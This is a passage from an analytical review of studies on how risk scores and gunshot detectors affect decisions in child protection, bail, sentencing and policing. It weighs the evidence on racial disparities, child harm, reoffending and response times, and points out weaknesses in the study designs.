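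The fault probably did not cause the gap. If it had, the gap should have closed once the county repaired the software, but it was 5.5 points in the months that followed. More likely, the families whose scores were too low tended to have long records. Adjusting for the type of error would then remove real differences between families, whatever score the worker saw, which would explain the drop from 3.5 to 0.2 points.

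In both periods the gap mostly disappears after adjusting for details such as the kind of allegation and the children's ages. Cheng and Chouldechova acknowledge that the records used to calculate the score may contain racial bias, so this does not show that the system treats families equally.

In a 2022 follow-up, De-Arteaga and colleagues measured the overall racial gap in investigation rates, without holding the score constant. After the launch, workers investigated 62% of reports involving a black child and 53% of the rest, a gap of 9 points, the same as before the launch. If the county had investigated the same number of families but chosen those with the highest displayed scores, the gap would have widened to 15 points, with rates of 66% and 51%. With correct scores, it might have been wider still, because the fault had tended to favour black families by understating their risk.

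These percentages are not comparable with those in the 2020 paper, which gives an overall investigation rate of about 45%. The follow-up gives 57% for nearly the same period, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

### Scores in the morning but not in the afternoon

Allegheny's workers nearly always had a score, even if it was wrong. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a county where some teams had no score. A supervisor and up to three caseworkers there meet for an hour to discuss up to four reports. They can close a report, send it for an informal assessment, or order a formal investigation, which may put a parent on a state register. Haim and Vaithianathan count both assessments and investigations as screening a report in.

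From 16 December 2021, the supervisor could open a dashboard with a score from 1 to 20, coloured from green to red. The score predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years, using 460 items from past records and nothing from the new report. The county's case management system could display the score only in morning sessions.

This arrangement has some advantages over an outage. Teams could know in advance when they would have no score, so surprise is unlikely to explain any difference. Caseworkers also signed up for sessions as their schedules allowed, so the morning and afternoon teams probably had similar skills.

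Haim and Vaithianathan set out to measure the effect with a difference-in-differences equation:

effect of access = change in the morning screen-in rate after launch − change in the afternoon screen-in rate after launch

The result is an intention-to-treat effect, because supervisors could leave the dashboard closed.

The data set has about 130,000 observations from October 2020 to September 2023, each representing one child in one report. The main estimates use only the roughly 22,800 observations for which the researchers knew which supervisor had led the meeting. With all adjustments, access to the score lowered the screen-in rate by about 4 percentage points for children at low or very low risk. This could be due to chance, since the confidence interval for the very low group runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 1 point. The abstract reports no effect at higher risk,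 though the estimate for the second-highest of the five risk groups is a rise of about 5 points.

Haim and Vaithianathan write that the effects faded after the first months, but they give no figures for this. Teams were using the score more by then. The researchers suggest that staff had either learned what they could from the score or begun to disregard it. If staff had learned from it, they would have applied the lesson in afternoon sessions too. The difference between the sessions would then shrink even if the tool had changed decisions in both. Haim and Vaithianathan doubt that staff saw enough scores to learn this way.

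### Problems with the comparison

The equation requires four screen-in rates, but the county's records provide only two. Times recorded before the launch were unreliable, so the researchers could not tell whether a morning or afternoon team had received each report. The abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, but the discussion of limitations calls such an estimator "impossible to implement". The published estimates appear to compare morning sessions after the launch with all other sessions, adjusting for the supervisor, the date and the type of case. Nobody can check whether morning and afternoon rates had moved in parallel before the launch.

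After the launch, the screen-in rate was 48% in the morning and 37% in the afternoon. At face value, access to the score raised the rate by 11 points. If access actually lowered it by 4 points, the morning teams' rate would have been 15 points higher than the afternoon teams' even without the score.

A difference that large is possible even though the average risk score was 11 in both sessions, because the score ignores what the caller said. On less busy days, reports that a morning team has no time for can go to an afternoon team. If morning teams start with the most urgent reports, the afternoon teams get less urgent ones. Haim and Vaithianathan see no reason to think the launch changed how the sessions differed, but only the missing records could confirm this. Assigning access at random would have avoided the problem. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports a trial in Northampton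 County that did so.

The paper is also inconsistent about its main finding. According to the abstract, access reduced the screen-in rate for low-risk reports. According to the results section, the effect of using the tool came mainly from *higher* screen-in rates at low and very low risk, but the same section also reports a reduction at low and medium risk. The abstract also reports that access shifted some cases from formal investigation to informal assessment, but in the fully adjusted estimates, access cut informal assessments by about 5 points in the lowest-risk group and made no significant difference to formal investigations.

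The paper also compares children with almost the same predicted risk who fall on either side of a boundary between colours, a test that does not depend on the time of day. A jump in the screen-in rate at a boundary would suggest that teams react to the colour. The rate rose where orange turns to red, but it fell where "very low" turns to "low", the opposite of the expected response to a warning, and showed no clear change at the other two boundaries. The change to red may have had some effect, but with such mixed results the rise could also be chance.

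### Cases where teams looked at the score

Haim and Vaithianathan also compare cases in which teams used the score with cases in which they did not:

| | Score used (4,424) | Score not used (7,819) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Screened in | 46% | 39% |
| Reported again within 720 days | 56% | 51% |
| Removed from home within 75 days | 0.36% | 0.13% |
| Removed from home within 720 days | 2.1% | 1.7% |

These differences are not estimates of the tool's effect, because supervisors chose when to open the dashboard and may have done so when a case was worrying or hard to decide. Children in such cases would be more likely to enter foster care whether or not anyone looked at a score. There were also few removals within 75 days, about 16 children in the first group and 10 in the second, and some of these children may be siblings.

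In another raw comparison in the same paper, covering about 40,000 observations, children were instead about 3 percentage points *less* likely to be reported again if the team had used the score. The result depends so much on which cases are compared that neither figure is a good guide to the score's effect.

### Why a score may change few decisions

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why access to a score might have little effect. It analyses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 reports. The county gave a similar score to some teams at random, and those teams were told to discuss each report before looking at its score.

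When the score agreed with their view, caseworkers took it as reassurance and moved on. They found mid-range scores uninformative, and one caseworker called them "useless". When a score contradicted them, they usually looked for a reason to discount it, for example that it gave too much weight to old history or could not reflect a new injury.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In both, the team had planned to close the report but reconsidered after seeing a high score, 16 in one case and 20 in the other. This fits the small size of the effects that Haim and Vaithianathan found, but not their direction, since no team in Douglas County closed a report because of a low score. The caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them and may have been more careful than usual.

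### Telling copying from checking

A missing score can't show whether people normally copy the score or check it. Suppose two offices each investigate 70% of their high-risk families. Workers in office A accept the score without opening the file, but read the file carefully when there is no score. Workers in office B always read the file and ignore the score. The table shows the share of high-risk families they investigate:

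| | Correct score | No score | Score far too low |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Office A | 70% | 70% | 20% |
| Office B | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The two offices would look the same during an outage but different when the score is wrong, because the score then no longer matches what is in the file. Office A would miss most of the children in danger, perhaps for years if nobody noticed the fault.

Allegheny's workers seem to have acted more like office B when the score was too low, and may have acted more like office A when a mistaken flag appeared. Measuring how much they relied on the score would require errors that affect families at random. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that creating such errors for an experiment with real children would be unethical, so researchers have to rely on accidental ones.

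## Rollouts and randomised trials in child protection

Researchers can still run experiments in which workers see a correct score for some families and none for others. Randomised trials in Colorado and Northampton County did this and followed the children afterwards. Other researchers have used the introduction of Allegheny's tool as a natural experiment, so researchers can check whether rollouts and trials of similar tools lead to the same conclusions.

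### Investigations before and after Allegheny's tool

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies 79,725 reports, mainly of neglect, made to Allegheny's hotline between 2010 and September 2019. Every such report made after August 2016 had a score, so there were no unscored reports from the same period to compare them with. The researchers therefore asked whether the gap between black and white families changed. They counted a report as black if it involved at least one black child.

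Before the launch, workers investigated reports about black families 10.9 percentage points more often than reports about white families. The tool's introduction reduced this gap by 3.3 points, or about a third. After adjustment for the details of each report and its risk score, the gap before the launch was 6.4 points, and the tool's introduction reduced it by 3.1 points.

This is the tool's effect only if the gap would otherwise have stayed the same. Rittenhouse and colleagues found no consistent trend before the launch and know of no other change to screening at that time. Still, the gap fell sharply in the launch year and then partly reopened, as it might after a brief rise in attention to fairness. Among reports with scores of 18 to 20, the gap of 9.2 points fell by 6 points, and that reduction lasted.

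Rittenhouse and colleagues think much of the change came from the default to investigate flagged families. But at first the scoring fault kept the flag from appearing for most of the families that should have had it, so the default can hardly explain all of the early drop. They describe the fault as affecting only a small fraction of reports, which doesn't fit the corrected data.

Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract to the county and still work with it, as the paper discloses. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) independently evaluated the tool in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if it led to further action, and a decision to screen out as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that the evaluation suggested decisions to investigate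 became more accurate, particularly for white children, but that it had limited power to detect effects.

### Removals and case openings

Allegheny's investigators don't see the score. The tool can therefore affect which children they remove from home only by changing which families they visit. For removals, Rittenhouse and colleagues had a comparison group in the abuse reports, which the county must investigate whatever the score. They used a triple difference:

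effect on the gap = (black change − white change in neglect reports) − (black change − white change in abuse reports)

This allows for anything that altered the racial gap in removals for both kinds of report. The table shows the changes implied by their unadjusted estimates, in the percentage of reports that led to a removal within three months:

| | Black | White | Black minus white |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
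| Neglect reports, where workers use the score | −1.4 | +0.5 | −1.9 |
| Abuse reports, always investigated | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.2 |

With adjustments, the racial gap in removals fell by 1.7 points, about half its earlier size. The confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3.5 points to a rise of 0.1, so the result is significant only at the 10% level.

Rittenhouse and colleagues suggest that the tool mainly increased investigations of high-risk white families. That should have raised removals of white children, but these removals rose no more after neglect reports than after abuse reports. Almost all of the change came from fewer removals of black children.

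This could mean that workers had spared black families needless removals or had missed more children in danger. To find out, the researchers counted screened-out reports in which a child entered foster care within six months. The rate fell from 3.0% to 2.7% for black families and from 1.5% to 1.2% for white ones. That is reassuring, but because of selective labels the measure includes only the missed children who later came to the agency's attention. This outcome also has no comparison group, since workers never screen out abuse reports.

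Investigations that did not confirm maltreatment became less common after neglect reports, for both races. Over the same years, they became 9 to 11 percentage points more common after abuse reports, where the tool was not used. Rittenhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that no general trend explains the improvement in neglect cases. But such a large change without the tool suggests that the standard for confirming maltreatment, or the mix of reports, was shifting. That makes confirmation a poor measure of whether an investigation was needed.

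A draft of the same paper, by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), also covers case openings, where the agency decides that a family needs continuing services or supervision. After neglect reports, investigators had opened cases 6.1 percentage points more often for black families than for white ones. The triple-difference estimate suggests that the tool reduced this gap by 5.6 points, which is significant at the 1% level. The published version leaves out case openings.

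The gap in case openings is hard to interpret because it covers only investigated families. Suppose a county investigates 100 white and 100 black families, and opens cases for 36 and 42 of them. The tool then leads workers to investigate 12 riskier white families in place of 12 of the original white families. Seven of the new families have cases opened, compared with one of the 12 they replaced. The rate for white families rises to 42% and the gap disappears, although nothing has changed for any black family.

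### Two baselines for the same workers

Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and other universities seemed to reach the opposite conclusion, that workers had reduced racial gaps that the tool alone would have caused. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, calculated the share of children in Allegheny whom workers investigated and the share that the score alone would have selected:

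| | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool, 2016 to 2018 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Score alone, 2016 to 2018 | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The two conclusions use different baselines. Rittenhouse and colleagues compare workers who have the tool with workers in the past, while Stapleton and colleagues compare such workers with a hypothetical county that has no human screeners. A score can be more unequal than workers' decisions and still narrow the racial gap in those decisions, for instance by leading workers to treat black and white families with the same score more alike.

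The fall from 7.8 to 7.1 points is much smaller than the 3.3-point fall that Rittenhouse and colleagues found, and could easily be due to chance. One of the two teams counted children, and the other counted reports. Stapleton and colleagues also had data from only 19 months before the launch, while Rittenhouse and colleagues had more than six years.

The 17.9-point gap is probably larger than the one that using the score would produce in practice. Stapleton and colleagues assumed that the county would investigate every child in the high-risk category, which is 58% of children, compared with about 47% for the workers. If the county investigated only the 26% with scores high enough for the flag, the gap would be 11.7 points. If it used the score to investigate as many children as the workers did, the gap would probably fall between these two figures, still well above 7 points.

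Stapleton and colleagues' results also depended heavily on the choice of data. In their original analysis, the investigation rates for workers with the tool matched the high rates in De-Arteaga and colleagues' 2022 follow-up. The rates fell by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points after the county supplied corrected records and different rules for which reports to exclude. This difference in data probably explains why the follow-up gave a higher investigation rate than the 2020 paper. The score was more accurate than the workers in the original analysis (51% to 46.5%), but less accurate with the new data (48.4% to 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which is more accurate.

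The team also asked workers how they had narrowed the gap. According to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, workers thought the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services, as black families more often do. A few deliberately tried to correct for this. Most said the gap narrowed as a side effect of looking at each family's situation, for example by ignoring a prison sentence from ten years earlier.

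### The Colorado trial

Grimon and Mills ran their trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. It covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Teams of about five people could see a score for randomly chosen households, and a household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available. Vaithianathan's research centre, not Grimon and Mills, built the scoring tool.

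Over the following months, children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, though the evidence is fairly weak (p = 0.068). The researchers also combined six kinds of visit that can indicate maltreatment, including injuries, avoidable emergency visits and exposure to drugs, into an index of harm, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell by 60% (p = 0.004).

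All six kinds of visit became less common, which is encouraging. But the researchers had planned to study the six separately, and chose the combined index and the test of the worst 1% later. There was no clear change in how often the agency removed children.

Teams that had the score seem to have made better choices about which families to investigate, although they did not investigate more families or favour those with high scores. Investigators found recent injuries in 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it did not. Notes from meetings where the team had the score mention siblings, custody and changes over time slightly more often. Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams from piecing together a family's history, which let them concentrate on what the caller had said.

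Better choices can explain the fall in harm only if investigations are very effective. The 70% of children whom teams did not investigate suffered 0.06 standard deviations less harm when the score was available. An investigation can't have protected these children, so teams must have become better at recognising who was safe. The riskier children must have moved into the investigated 30%, raising the average risk there by about 0.14 standard deviations (0.06 × 0.7 ÷ 0.3). Yet the overall results imply that this group also suffered slightly less harm than the children investigated without a score. Investigations may prevent enough harm to more than offset the added risk, or chance may have made the score's effect look larger than it was.

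### An outage within the trial

Teams tried to open the score for about 300 children, 11% of those assigned to have one, but found it temporarily unavailable. These children suffered about as much harm as those assigned to have no score. The difference was 0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.10. Grimon and Mills use this comparison as a placebo test, since being assigned a score should not help if nobody sees it.

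The outages are also a small natural experiment on the same tool and teams. The figures imply that harm was about 0.08 standard deviations higher when the score was unavailable than when teams could open it. The trial implies a similar benefit, about 0.06, for children whose score was available. But with so few children, the outage result could be chance. The failures may not have been random either. The main data system was down or slow on some days, which has nothing to do with the families. However, the system also had trouble producing scores in time for reports that arrived overnight, and those may be more serious.

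As in the Dane County bail trial, the same people decided with and without the tool, so neither comparison shows how teams would have done if they had never used it. Grimon and Mills found no sign that results for families without a score depended on how many others had one that day. The estimated benefit was steady over the first three quarters of the trial, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out learning.

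### Racial gaps and decisions by the score alone

In the Colorado trial, teams without the score investigated low-risk black children about 43 percentage points more often than other low-risk children. Access to the score removed almost all of this gap. But only 170 children in the trial were black, and some of the groups being compared had as few as 23 children. The preregistered test showed a smaller reduction that could be due to chance.

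Gaps in harm also seemed to shrink by more than half for black, Hispanic and low-income children and for girls, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported strong evidence that some of the gaps had changed, but that finding came from a problem with a statistics command.

To estimate how the score would do alone, Grimon and Mills imagined a rule that investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores, the same share as the teams investigated. They applied it to the children whose teams had no score:

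- Where the team and the rule agreed, they used the harm that actually followed.
- Where only the team had investigated, they assumed the child would have been no worse off without an investigation, which favours the rule.
- Where only the rule would have investigated, they tried a range of values for how much harm an investigation prevents.

Even with the assumption in its favour, the rule did slightly worse than teams that had the score, unless an investigation prevents more than one standard deviation of harm. One standard deviation is twice the difference in harm between children who entered foster care and those who did not. But the difference between the rule and the teams was within the margin of error, so it is plausible but not proven that teams with the score do better than the score alone.

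Following the rule would also have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams without a score did. Stapleton and colleagues also found that a score alone can widen gaps, but they compared different numbers of investigations, a problem this comparison avoids.

### The Northampton trial

In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) report a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Supervisors in Northampton County decided which cases needed closer scrutiny, and some received a risk score alongside the usual records. Access to the score led to more foster care placements and more services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes.

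The fall in later reports suggests that the extra help protected children, but some of the fall could be due to the foster placements themselves, because neighbours and teachers have less reason to report a family whose child no longer lives at home. Whether more placements are an improvement depends on how those children would have fared at home. Hospital records like Colorado's would help to answer this.

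### Do the rollouts and trials agree?

The table sets these studies beside the comparison of morning and afternoon meetings and a much larger study of adoption:

| Study | What varied | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Introduction of the tool, for black and white families | Racial gaps in investigations and removals | Narrower |
| Stapleton and colleagues | Workers with the tool or the score alone (hypothetical) | Racial gap in investigations | Narrower with workers |
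| Haim and Vaithianathan | Access to the score by time of day | Investigations and assessments of low-risk children | Perhaps fewer |
| Grimon and Mills | Random access by household | Harm seen in hospitals | Less |
| | | Racial gap in investigations | Perhaps narrower |
| Baron and colleagues | Random access to the score | Placements of highest-risk children | More |
| | | Later reports | Fewer |
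| | | Racial disparities | No evidence of widening |
| Eiermann | Adoption of tools in 121 counties | Confirmed maltreatment | Fewer cases among black and Hispanic children, more among high-risk children |

In both the rollouts and the trials, giving people a score did not widen racial gaps in their decisions. But the trials can't confirm the size of the change in Allegheny. Even if half of Northampton's referrals involved black children, its trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the investigation gap only if the change were about 8 points or more. Allegheny's gap changed by 3.3 points, which is detectable only with tens of thousands of reports. However, Allegheny launched its score on a single date, so even a large sample can't rule out other changes that year as the cause.

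Some differences probably reflect the setting. Allegheny's gap narrowed most among high-risk families, where the tool has a default, while Colorado's seemed to narrow among low-risk ones. The Colorado tool had no default, and teams there did not respond to high scores by investigating more. Northampton's supervisors did act on high scores, perhaps because their task was to choose cases for extra attention.

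*Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) gives further evidence that the setting matters. Eiermann matched more than a million investigations from before and after counties began using risk-scoring tools during investigations. Confirmed maltreatment fell by about 1% overall, but the effects varied by county. The tools did not reduce repeat confirmations, which seems at odds with the fall in later reports in Northampton, though agencies confirm only some reports. Counties also chose when to adopt the tools, so other changes may have affected the results.

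Later reports fell in the Northampton trial and did not change significantly in the Colorado trial. The true effects could still be similar, because the Colorado estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of 17% to a rise of 8%.

The studies also measure different kinds of success. Allegheny's rollout provides good evidence on how evenly the agency treats families, but its measures of children's safety come from the agency's own records. Colorado's hospital data are a better guide to safety, but the result depends on investigations preventing a lot of harm. Rittenhouse and other researchers are now testing whether they do in Allegheny, by studying families near the score at which the flag appears. Families just above and just below that score should be similar, except that workers investigate more of the flagged families.

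## Risk scores in courts and gunshot detectors in policing

Some American courts have used risk scores for decades, long enough for researchers to study whether the scores still influence decisions after the first year or two. Chicago's police introduced a gunshot detector and later withdrew it, so researchers can also study whether removing a system reverses the effects of introducing it.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

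After an arrest in Kentucky, a judge decides whether the person must pay bail to leave jail before trial. In June 2011, a new law required a risk assessment as part of that decision. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) examine the law as one of two case studies of how judges use such tools. In a separate study of more than a million criminal cases, Stevenson found that judges changed how they set bail but released only slightly more people. These changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new crimes before trial also rose, although supporters of risk assessment had hoped to release more people without more crime.

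Kentucky was already scoring defendants before the law, and had done so since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*, an article about research by the economist Alex Albright. The law added a recommendation that judges not require money bail from defendants whose score fell below a cut-off. Albright estimated the recommendation's effect with a difference-in-differences design, using defendants above the cut-off as the comparison group.

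The recommendation made "lenient bail" (bail without a demand for money) about 50% more common. Judges already had scores before June 2011, so new information can't easily explain the increase. The law may also have made judges look at scores they used to ignore, but that should have little effect near the cut-off, where people on either side have almost the same score.

A 50% rise in lenient bail is compatible with the small rise in releases that Stevenson found, because many people who face money bail pay it and go home. Dropping the requirement changes what they pay but not whether they stay in jail.

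Albright's explanation is that if a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the judge can deflect blame by pointing out that release was the official recommendation. However, judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for black defendants than for white defendants with the same score.

Racial gaps can also widen without any judge treating black and white defendants differently. Suppose judges in two counties release 40% of defendants. After a reform, judges in the first county, which has 900 white and 100 black defendants, release 60%, while judges in the second, which has 500 of each, still release 40%. The release rate across the two counties is now 53% for white defendants and 43% for black ones. Stevenson and Albright both found something like this in Kentucky, where much of the increase in disparity came from regional differences in how much judges followed the advice.

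### Sentencing in Virginia

In July 2002, Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences. The legislature wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. If a person's score fell below a cut-off, a box on the front of the sentencing worksheet recommended an alternative punishment, but judges could ignore the recommendation.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, first compared people just below the cut-off with people just above it. Those just above were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. The recommendation therefore affected sentences, although judges followed it in only 44% of cases where it appeared. Prosecutors may also have responded to it, because most convictions come from guilty pleas and the score was available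 during negotiations.

To find the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared the change in sentences for eligible offenders with the change for offenders whose crimes or records made them ineligible. The table gives estimates from their *Online Appendix* (2023), which cover about 64,600 cases from two years before the launch to two years after it:

| | Estimated effect | Confidence interval |
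|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of jail or prison | +1.0 point | −0.7 to +2.7 |
| Sentence length | +4% | 0 to +9% |
| Chance of a new felony conviction within three years | +0.8 points | −0.2 to +1.8 |

The risk score did not reduce incarceration, even though it could only be used to recommend leniency. Judges seem to have taken the absence of a recommendation for leniency as advice against it. They gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, and the two changes cancelled out.

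Locking up riskier people instead of safer ones should still have reduced crime. In Kleinberg and colleagues' (2018) simulation of bail decisions, an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24% without increasing the jail population. A fall of that size in Virginia would have lowered the reconviction rate from 19.2% to 14.6%, but the confidence interval rules out a fall of half a percentage point or more.

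### Why reoffending did not fall

The main reason seems to be that judges did not want to lock up young people. Being under 30 added 13 points to a person's score, while five or more previous spells in jail or prison added only nine. Judges usually treat youth as a reason for mercy. Among defendants with the same score and recommended sentence under the state's ordinary guidelines, those under 23 got sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants did. Black defendants got sentences about 12% longer than others in the same comparison, similar to the pattern Albright found in Kentucky.

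Even so, using the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. The increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

In Stevenson and Doleac's simulations, following every recommendation would also have reduced incarceration, by 19 percentage points if every low-risk person avoided custody, or by 7 points if those facing prison got a year in jail instead. In the published version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) weigh this benefit against the longer sentences for young people. A judge who departs from the score out of mercy isn't making a prediction error, but a study that counts only reoffending will make that judge look worse than one who cares only about preventing it.

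The score was also not very accurate. In a random pair of people, one who reoffends and one who does not, the one who reoffends has the higher score about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Stevenson and Doleac's machine-learning model, which used more data, reached only 59%.

The score's influence also faded in Virginia. The jump in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. Judges spared 45–50% of low-risk offenders from custody in the early years but only 35–40% by 2017. The effects of training and novelty may have worn off, or judges may have decided that the score was not very informative. *Judging Risk* found wide variation in how Virginia's judges used it. In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, half said they always or almost always considered the score, while 38% said they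 relied mainly on their own experience.

### Scores as cover

Better information can hardly explain the effect of a second Virginia score, for sex offenders. The score could only recommend longer sentences, but after Virginia introduced it in 2001, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24%.

Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score protects a judge who gives a lenient sentence from public backlash if the person offends again. Albright gives the same explanation for Kentucky. It is plausible, but rape cases are a small part of the data, and something else may have changed for those cases that year.

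*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large criminal courts, describes judges citing risk scores selectively to justify harsher conditions before trial. Where judges mainly use a score this way, an outage would remove a justification but little information. Their decisions might change while their predictions stayed as accurate as before.

### How the Dane County trial compares

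The randomised trial in Dane County that Imai and colleagues first analysed gives a fairer comparison than either state. In that trial too, the recommendation changed some decisions but did not reduce mistakes.

The trial was too small to confirm the statewide results, though. With about 940 hearings in each group and a release rate of 75%, it had at least an 80% chance of detecting a change in the release rate only if the change was about 5.6 percentage points or more. It could easily have missed a rise as small as Kentucky's. It also involved only one judge, and the Virginia survey suggests that another judge might have ignored the score.

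The evidence from Kentucky and Virginia covers many judges and many years, unlike the trial. But each state changed its rules on one date, so the estimates depend on the comparison group. In Virginia, trends for eligible and ineligible offenders showed no sign of diverging before the launch, and the state kept careful records of every other change to its sentencing rules. The Virginia result about reoffending is therefore the strongest of the three.

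### ShotSpotter's introduction in Chicago

ShotSpotter uses microphones to detect and locate gunfire, so police can go to the scene even if nobody calls 911. Without it, police rely on callers. Its alerts affect where officers go, and an officer checking an alert can't answer another call.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, Topper and Ferrazares (2024) used Chicago's district-by-district rollout of gunshot detectors to study how quickly police responded to 911 calls. After a district got the detectors, dispatchers took 23% longer to send officers to calls, officers arrived 13% later, and arrests became less likely. These figures come from a draft, and the *Journal of Human Resources* published a revised version in July 2026.

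These harms are large, but they fall on people who called about something else, while the detector is meant to help people who have been shot. Hecke (2026), in *Study: ShotSpotter may have saved 49 lives a year in Chicago*, describes a working paper on more than 41,000 shooting victims from 2010 to September 2024. Victims in areas with sensors were less likely to die than victims in nearby areas without them. The system cost $9 million a year, and the difference could amount to 49 lives a year, though the researchers say their findings are not conclusive.

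If gunshot sensors do save lives, it is probably by speeding up the response rather than by revealing unreported shootings. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* covers a one-year pilot in North Carolina. The sensors more than doubled gunshot notifications, but of 52 serious incidents, 50 led to a 911 call and only 26 to a sensor alert, so at most two could have been known from the sensors alone. The median police response became 1.2 minutes faster, and the researchers could not tell whether gun violence changed.

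A city has to weigh faster help for people who have been shot against slower help for other callers. Response times for only one group can't show whether ShotSpotter improved police decisions about where to go.

### Chicago after the sensors went off

Chicago switched off its ShotSpotter gunshot sensors in September 2024. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* compares police response times to the most urgent 911 calls, excluding those about gunshots. The table shows how many minutes faster police became. SoundThinking, which sells ShotSpotter, calculated the 2.0-minute figure from the project's data.

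| | Areas that had sensors | Areas that never did | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Six months before and six months after | 4.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| First nine months of 2024 and of 2025 | 2.36 | 1.10 | 1.26 |

The first comparison compares a summer with a winter, and SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* argues that the difference is seasonal. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the monthly figures it extracted are a real problem for the project. Response times in the areas with sensors had already fallen to the same level as those elsewhere by July and August, before the shutdown, and they did not become much faster until December. If alerts had been keeping officers busy, most of the improvement should have come in October.

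SoundThinking also writes that a year-on-year comparison would have shown almost no effect. The project's site includes such a comparison, which shows a difference of 1.26 minutes. If responses had averaged about ten minutes before the sensors arrived, that difference would fully reverse Topper and Ferrazares's 13% delay.

The agreement may be a coincidence. Between the same two periods, homicides in the areas with sensors fell by 32% and violent crime by 11%. Fewer shootings leave officers freer to answer other calls, especially in the most violent areas, which are the ones that had sensors. The city, county and state had also put more money into preventing violence. The project gives no margin of error for its response times. Its director, Robert Vargas, acknowledged that the study was not meant to "establish definitive causation", according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection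 report* (2026). He promised a causal analysis for August 2026.

### What a sound study of the removal would need

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the removal. A better one would use the same months over several years and check whether response times in areas with and without sensors had moved together before September 2024. It would also include similarly violent neighbourhoods in cities that kept their detectors, because Chicago's areas without sensors are mostly much safer. Records of how many officers were on duty would help separate the effect of alerts from that of staffing.

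Adding gunshot calls, as SoundThinking wants, would create a selective labels problem, because response times exist only for gunfire that police know about. When the sensors are off, the records include only gunfire that someone called in. The average response time could then rise or fall without any change in how police respond to a given shooting.

Researchers can avoid this by starting from the victims, whom hospitals and medical examiners record whether or not there was an alert. But they would need many victims to detect an effect. About 2,100 shootings took place in the areas with sensors in 2023, and roughly 17% of Chicago's shooting victims die. If losing the sensors causes 49 more deaths a year, the death rate in those areas should rise by about 2.3 percentage points. To detect that rise, a simple before-and-after comparison needs about 4,400 victims in each period, or about two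 years of shootings at the 2023 rate. It will take longer now that shootings are rarer, and adding a comparison group would take longer still because the group's own random variation adds to the error.

### Why removal need not undo introduction

Even a perfect study of the removal might not show the opposite of Topper and Ferrazares's result, because people adapt to a system while they have it. SoundThinking cites a report by Pittsburgh's city controller that 911 calls have fallen by 50% since the city began using ShotSpotter. If residents have stopped calling because they expect the sensors to alert police, switching the sensors off would leave police knowing less than they did before they had them. In that case, the public rather than the staff would have become dependent on the system. The calls may also have fallen for other reasons, such as less gunfire.

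Staff also turn over. Kentucky has had a risk score for half a century, so few of its judges can have worked without one. Taking the score away would show how judges who have always had one decide without it, which may be quite different from how judges decided in 1975.

A system's influence can also fade before anyone removes it, as it did in Virginia and perhaps with the child protection dashboard, so removing it changes little even if introducing it changed a lot. When Virginia replaced its nonviolent score in 2013 with one that left out employment and marriage, Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that incarceration, sentence length, racial disparities or reoffending changed. That may mean the two scores were equally good, or that judges had stopped giving either much weight.

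Removing gunshot detectors also leaves behind the police records they helped create. Years of alerts have sent officers to particular streets, where they have made stops and arrests they would not otherwise have made. If police keep using those records to decide where to patrol, the system would still partly affect the areas that had sensors after the microphones are gone.

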